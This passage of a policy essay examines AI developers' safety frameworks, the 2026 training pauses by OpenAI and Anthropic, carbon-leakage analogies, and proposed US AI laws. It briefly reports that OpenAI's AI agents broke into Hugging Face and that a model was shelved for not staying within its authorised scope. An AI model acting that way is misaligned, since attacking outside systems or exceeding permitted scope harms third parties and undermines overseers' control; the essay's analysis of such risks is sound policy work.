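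OpenAI's clause sets a minimum level of protection, which Anthropic's scenarios lack, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor's rated 3, OpenAI could in principle drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor, if it judged the added risk to be small. The clause may also change. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

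All three companies have said in writing that they could lower their precautions if a rival is careless, but only Anthropic has reorganised its whole policy around this idea.

### Was the rewrite justified?

Williams and Freund were at first somewhat negative about the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny and perhaps led regulators to step in, whereas publishing a report that finds high risk and then going ahead will attract much less attention. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to solve the problem Anthropic describes.

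Rivals may also copy the retreat. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and if the company best known for its pause commitment calls such commitments unrealistic, the others have an excuse to weaken theirs. The rewrite was meant as a response to careless competitors, but it could lead more companies to become careless.

Some people also feel misled, because Anthropic had let many of them believe the commitment was binding despite the escape clause. Williams and Freund were less troubled, because they had never thought a pause was likely.

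One defence of Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is that the alternatives were worse. If it had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk it was adding. Instead, it dropped the promise openly and offered something else.

Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally, and it publicly grades itself against a list of nonbinding safety goals. It must get outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders can't assess it. Williams and Freund would have liked firmer commitments that cost little,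 such as a minimum number of staff working on the safety goals.

The old incentives were arguably worse than either side of this debate admits. Under the if-then rules, a company's own employees judged whether a model had crossed a threshold, and finding that it had could have stopped the company's work. A promise to pause therefore gives a developer a reason not to notice danger, and that reason gets stronger as rivals get closer. Using an outside tester could have removed this conflict of interest.

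Williams and Freund also say that if, as Anthropic argues, only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

### What developers ask of the law

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, it warned that developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It wrote that the bill would create a level playing field where disclosure is "mandatory, not optional".

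This is the supporters' argument for a plan duty, applied to disclosure. Later events suggest that requiring every firm to disclose does little on its own. California's framework duty began in January 2026. It meant that Anthropic's rivals had to publish a plan, but no one had required them to adopt a strict one. Less than two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, giving competition as a main reason.

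The legal duty also did not stop Anthropic from weakening its voluntary plan. The company covers its statutory obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can change the more ambitious voluntary plan without changing the document the law requires.

Since then both companies have asked for more than disclosure. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. In November Amodei set out principles for a federal law, arguing that self-regulation was not enough because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public (summarised in Spanish in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes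 para frenar la IA de frontera*).

*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's statement of 30 November, makes the level-playing-field argument most plainly. It calls shared safety standards essential if progress is to continue without putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. OpenAI also complained that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. A law requiring rivals to be careful would address the first concern, but addressing the second would also require someone to check on them.

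Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers agree on common limits, measured partly by "perplexity", a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal didn't specify the milestone or who would verify that a company had reached it. OpenAI did publish years of its own perplexity data, which it regards as commercially sensitive, so it had given something up before anyone else agreed.

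A company usually gives up nothing by endorsing a law until the law passes, and it can safely ask for strict rules that it doesn't expect to get. In June Amodei promised substantial financial backing for Anthropic's legislative proposals, which is a better sign of sincerity than an essay. Taking the precautions before any law requires them would be a better sign still, and both companies did some of that in 2026.

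### The pauses of 2026

Racing pressure does not seem to have been overwhelming. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training or releases that year while their rivals carried on, even though no law required it.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment | Two weeks in summer |
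| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | The initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the company's summer pauses. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Separately, early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI also stopped some internal work that could run code or reach the internet, and kept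 its work on Astra on hold until it met a stricter security standard.

OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported at the end of that month that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

These cases count against the view that competition makes restraint impossible, but most of OpenAI's pauses followed an embarrassing failure or an alarming test result. After its agents had attacked another company, carrying on could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits and new regulation, so even a company that cared only about winning might have stopped for two weeks. California can also fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so a promise OpenAI made voluntarily may have had some legal force by then.

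Anthropic's delay in November looks like a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. He announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and called six weeks "substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

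The delay is small by another measure. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, a year of work would produce as much progress as 104 weeks at the old pace. Stopping all work for six weeks would reduce that to 92 weeks, but Anthropic delayed only the first stage of training for one model.

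Anthropic could also afford the delay unusually well, because it had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but that is weak evidence of what investors thought of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares.

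That blog is hostile to Anthropic, but it raises a serious problem. Outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original November date and nobody outside will see the training begin in January. Anthropic also kept releasing new versions of its models, the last of them ten days before the flotation. The claim does have some independent support. In October Anthropic had told prospective investors that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. It also warned there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

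Mythos is the longest delay and probably the one that set its developer back the most. In October, according to the same blog, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held the model back for about four months and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is long enough for a rival to catch up, so this is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a real competitive advantage for caution. The size of the loss is Anthropic's own estimate, though, and the loss would have been smaller if the company's engineers could use the model in the meantime.

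These pauses are limited as evidence because the companies chose when to stop and restart, so the record includes only pauses they thought they could manage. The commitment that Anthropic dropped in February could have forced it to stop at the worst possible moment, for as long as the safeguards took to build. A company may willingly pause for six weeks and still refuse to promise an open-ended pause. The pauses therefore count against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible, but they don't show that Anthropic was wrong about long pauses.

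The test would be harder if a rival were visibly pulling ahead during the pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Freedom Bunker is a partisan site and a weak source for anything except the reactions it collects. Even if the count is right, the releases would be evidence of leakage only if Google made them sooner, or with fewer precautions, because its competitors had slowed down. Google may have planned them months before.

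Some commentators think the whole exercise is far too small to matter. Alongside the delay, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this wait was. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, nothing in 2026 came close to testing whether companies can take enough care on their own.

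Permanent costs may put more pressure on a developer than short pauses do. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that applies to all the work it monitors, a rival that skipped the monitoring could do a fifth more of the same work with the same chips. Unlike a six-week delay, this disadvantage would continue for as long as the rival went without monitoring. Requiring all developers to monitor their models would remove it. Otherwise, OpenAI has to accept the disadvantage indefinitely or quietly cut back on monitoring when money is tight.

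### Do leading firms want rules that burden their rivals?

When a company asks to be regulated, people may suspect that it wants the rules to burden its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made this accusation after Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for frontier laboratories, which can afford large legal teams, let established companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

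The usual reply is that the rules exempt small companies. Amodei wants his proposed law to cover only frontier developers. In its policy, Anthropic asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and the three state laws require a framework only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Le Pogam's company would presumably have no obligations under any of these.

This answers the charge for ordinary start-ups, but not for the few companies that might threaten the leaders. Any fixed cost of compliance would still be a far greater burden for a challenger that has just passed $500 million in revenue than for a leader with $50 billion, and a company may hesitate to grow past the threshold.

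The requests are better evidence of companies' motives than the exemptions are. SB 53 fits the suspicion that companies seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors fairly well, because Anthropic already published most of what the law requires and so had little to change. Amodei's later proposals fit it less well. He wants regulators to be able to block a launch, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, and companies like his would be the first affected. He also wants states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones, and developers to remain liable in court even if they comply, according to Diario TI. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to ask for either.

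His proposed waiting period is harder to interpret, because it could weaken or protect Anthropic's position as one of the leaders, depending on which models it covered. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models. If the rule applied only to models that beat the best in the world, it would hold back the leader while others caught up. If it applied whenever a developer greatly improved on its own last model, all developers would have to wait and the leader would keep its lead.

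Amodei also wants the domestic rules to be accompanied by export controls on advanced chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. He could reasonably argue that without them, a slowdown in America would give the lead to developers that American law doesn't reach. The same controls would also keep Anthropic's cheapest foreign competitors short of computing power. They would have both effects whatever his motives were, so his motives are a poor guide to whether the controls are a good idea.

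## Rules that limit leakage

Export controls are one way to keep a rule from shifting business to firms it doesn't cover. Carbon markets have used two others, free allowances and a charge on imports. Both have gaps that would reappear in any version for AI.

### Free allowances and the border charge

The EU's older tool gives exposed factories most of their allowances free. The number depends on a factory's output and on a benchmark, which is roughly the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest tenth of plants making the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benchmark is 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and a steelworks emits 2 tonnes. It needs to buy allowances for about 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. The steelworks still has a reason to cut emissions, because it saves the full carbon price on every tonne it cuts, and it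 has little reason to leave, because it loses the free allowances if it stops producing. But the government gives up the money it could have raised by selling those allowances, and steel stays cheap, so builders have little reason to use less of it.

The EU is gradually replacing free allowances with the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since its definitive phase began in January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge on the emissions from producing them. They pay by buying certificates, whose price is tied to the price of EU allowances. An importer can deduct any carbon price the producer paid at home, plus an amount that matches the free allowances a European factory still gets. The second deduction shrinks every year and disappears in 2034.

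In 2026 that deduction is 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.365 tonnes in the example. If allowances cost €80, an importer of 1,000 tonnes of the same steel pays for 635 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or €50,800. In 2034 it would pay for all 2,000 tonnes, or €160,000. If the producer had paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the 2034 bill would fall to €120,000. A European steelworks with the same emissions faces the same carbon cost, so moving production abroad and importing the steel would not avoid it.

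The charge doesn't help exporters. Once its free allowances are gone, a European steelworks selling to Brazil will compete there with mills that pay nothing for carbon. The EU could refund the difference, but that might break world trade rules on subsidies. The charge also doesn't cover most products made from steel. A European washing-machine factory pays more for its materials, while its foreign competitors can ship finished machines to Europe without paying the charge.

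Foreign producers can also reroute their cleaner goods. Suppose a company has an electric mill that emits 0.4 tonnes per tonne of steel and a coal-fired mill of the same size that emits 2. It used to send half of each mill's output to Europe. If it instead sends all the electric mill's steel to Europe and sells the coal-fired mill's steel elsewhere, the emissions subject to the charge fall by two-thirds, but the company's total emissions stay the same.

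### Border charges and subsidies for AI

The closest AI counterpart to a free allowance would be public money for precautions. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing needs, and a government could lend that much computing power to any developer that monitors its models as strictly. This would help a careful developer compete even against rivals that can't be regulated. But taxpayers would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, and extra computing power wouldn't make up for a three-month delay.

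The AI Act already works much like the border charge, because any developer that sells a model in the EU has the same duties wherever it is based. It also has the rerouting problem, since a developer can sell Europeans its best-tested model and keep a riskier one for its own engineers or for customers elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to control at the border than steel, which has to pass through a port.

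The EU could close much of the first gap by requiring any developer that wants to sell in Europe to have a company-wide framework that includes unreleased models. Article 22 took this approach to climate plans, and ExxonMobil and Qatar threatened to stop doing business in Europe. With AI, the EU would be claiming authority over research in California on models that no European customer uses, and the US government would probably resist.

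The EU could require businesses that use downloaded weights, such as banks, to build products only on models whose developers have an adequate framework. This would stop ordinary customers from switching to a developer that ignores the Act, but it wouldn't stop attackers. European companies would also lose access to some of the cheapest models.

### Rules that start with training

A duty that begins when a developer trains a model avoids both gaps in principle, because training comes before internal use or publication. The American state laws apply from training, but New York's covers only companies that do some of their work in the state. Under a national law, developers could no longer avoid the duty by moving to Texas, though they could still move abroad if they could find enough chips.

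Because developers need chips, governments could bar data centres from renting out enough computing power for a frontier model to customers without a safety framework. This rule would cover developers that never sell anything and those that give their weights away.

American controls on chip sales to China show how hard such a rule would be to enforce, although their aim is different. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries. The Commerce Department addressed this loophole only on 16 November, with an interim rule. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A framework condition would need similar policing, and a developer could also try to split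 one training run among several data centres.

Public purchasing is easier to use. A government can refuse to buy AI from any developer without an adequate plan, and it needs no authority over foreign companies to do so. But a developer that doesn't want government contracts can ignore the condition, so the condition closes few leakage routes by itself.

### Thresholds that cover likely substitutes

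The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on frontier AI in the United States, also starts with training. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

Under the bill, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it deploys. Large developers would also need a framework and an annual audit, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer is large if it spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years and had revenue above $50 million.

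Anthropic proposed a different test in June 2026. Its rules would cover developers of very large models if they had annual AI revenue above $500 million or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table applies these tests and the state laws' revenue test to three invented developers, each with a model large enough to qualify.

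| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue, spending $2 billion a year | No framework duty | No framework duty | Covered |
| Challenger earning $200 million and spending $500 million a year | No framework duty | Covered | Not covered |
| Established firm earning $600 million from AI and spending $300 million a year | Covered | No framework duty | Covered |

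Each test leaves out at least one rival. The start-up may worry a careful developer most, because it can train a competing model and hire away engineers before it has any customers. The FRONTIER Act would cover the start-up if its revenue test were removed. Writing a plan would cost little for a company that spends $2 billion a year on AI.

Regulators could raise the bill's thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If better methods let developers train equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall outside the law until Congress changed it.

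### Federal law and stricter states

The FRONTIER Act would do more than the state laws to control what a plan contains. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and would license independent bodies to assess the precautions of the very largest developers. These bodies would consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

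That is an outside benchmark, though possibly a generous one. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes.

Most fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The developer in the earlier example, with $20 billion in revenue, could be fined $90 million for a 90-day breach, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York and up to $600 million in the EU. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer couldn't avoid such an order by keeping the model to itself.

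In return, the July bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its supporters want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses and could drive some services out of a state (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument applies better to AI laws in general than to frontier laws, which mostly exempt small developers.

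Preventing leakage is a weak reason for Congress to override state laws. A national minimum would already stop developers from escaping all rules by moving to another state. If one state required more, a developer selling across the country would gain little by moving. A developer that used its model only internally might gain more, but Congress could address that with strict federal rules on internal use. Overriding state laws would also stop states from responding to new risks while Congress was deadlocked.

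Trahan has since moved away from the override. On 19 November she published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Ten days later, she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outlet's companion article, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective.

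Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto their bills. He has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, 31 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto if every member votes.

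### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic shared its own draft bill with members of Congress in autumn 2026. The bill would require testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews, and would override some state laws on these subjects. According to Baker Botts, the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

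The newsletter thezvi collected reactions, most of them hostile. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, objected that states would lose powers to suspend a dangerous model, while the federal government would face an "absurdly high bar" for using its own. He thinks the bill would leave people less protected than they are now. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that Anthropic's June proposal had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the proposal's strictest measures. He considers the bill weaker than that. The bill is also hard to reconcile with the principles Amodei published in November, which would let states set stricter rules.

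The lawyer Charlie Bullock was less critical, calling the bill pretty reasonable. He thought its weak emergency powers might make sense to someone who feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. But he criticised the bill for not requiring auditors to hold government licences, as the FRONTIER Act would for the bodies that assess the largest developers. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

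On 5 November Baker Botts described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

### Duties that depend on rivals

A legislature worried about foreign competitors could impose a light duty now and a stricter one once those competitors are bound as well. Some of Anthropic's voluntary commitments work this way. A law with this design would protect careful firms from being undercut by those competitors, but it would also delay the precautions that the stricter duty requires.

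A rule that waits for others to act may be delayed forever. The EU offered to raise its 2020 emissions reduction target from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts, but it never formally adopted the higher target. The 1997 Kyoto climate treaty could take effect only after countries producing 55% of industrialised countries' emissions had joined. When the United States refused, the treaty couldn't start without Russia, which didn't ratify it until late 2004.

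If a stricter duty takes effect only once every rival is bound too, the least willing government can block it. Legislators could instead have the duty take effect once comparable laws cover, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training. But the remaining 20% might be enough for one uncovered developer to build a leading model.

Governments would spend less time waiting for each other if their laws tightened by default. Suppose the EU and the US both pass laws that tighten on 1 January 2029, and each may suspend its stricter duty after a year if the other hasn't applied its own. Each then risks at most a year of unequal competition. If each law instead tightened only after the other had, both could keep the lighter duty indefinitely.

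Recognising foreign rules can also encourage governments to act. Under the border charge, a country that introduces its own carbon price keeps money that its exporters' customers would otherwise pay to the EU. The EU could similarly accept a framework approved under an equivalent American law, sparing the developer the cost of a second assessment. But safety plans are harder to compare than carbon prices, which are amounts of money. If the EU recognised a law that let developers set their own limits on risk, developers would have a reason to choose that law.

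### Agreements between developers

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law may prevent this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a pact could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. A law that imposes the same delay on every developer avoids this problem because it requires no agreement between them.

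U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed an exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training or release of models. Before a joint delay, they would have to tell the Justice Department which risk they meant to reduce and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

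Under the bill, the attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. This is in effect a test of whether the leakage rate would exceed 100%. An earlier version, which Schiff and Banks submitted as an amendment to the annual defence bill, lacked this test (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026).

An article in Just Security supports the antitrust exemption on the ground that competition leaves companies less time to build safeguards and assess risks. Antitrust officials are more sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the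 law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter's argument is stronger for sharing information than for agreeing to delay. The article cites official guidance from 2014 that supports exchanging technical details of cyber threats, but this may not settle whether competitors are allowed to coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, which could give companies some certainty without changing the law.

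Developers can also profit from a joint delay in a way they can't from a lone one. Dean Ball argues that they earn their margins in the few months before rivals catch up. If so, the leaders could earn those margins for longer by agreeing to postpone their next models. The public would have trouble spotting this motive because the bill would keep the companies' notices secret. The bill's explicit ban on price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to the part on sharing information, so only the requirement of a safety purpose is left to prevent abuse of a joint delay.

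The proposal's prospects were unclear in early December. Gold (2026) reported the attempt in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, and lawmakers were still discussing additions to the defence bill at the end of November. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opposes any exemption. Even if the exemption passes, it will reduce the pressure to race only among companies that join a pact, and a developer that stays out could gain from their delay.

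### The US-China dialogue

An American law or pact would probably do little to restrain Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are among the main alternatives to American ones. Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for discussing incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Neither arrangement requires developers to adopt a plan.

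The incident channel could still help with duties that depend on rivals, because each government might learn sooner when a developer in the other country had lost control of a model. It would reveal less about models that hadn't yet caused an incident. To verify a joint limit on training, the two countries would probably have to let inspectors examine data centres or the records of large training runs, which would be far more intrusive.

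Chip controls give China less reason to trust a safety agreement with the United States, which is trying to hold back China's AI industry. But the controls also let the United States offer chips in exchange for safety frameworks and inspections. One proposal that lawmakers hoped to attach to the defence bill would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It could slow Chinese developers, but American negotiators could no longer offer those chips without another act of Congress.
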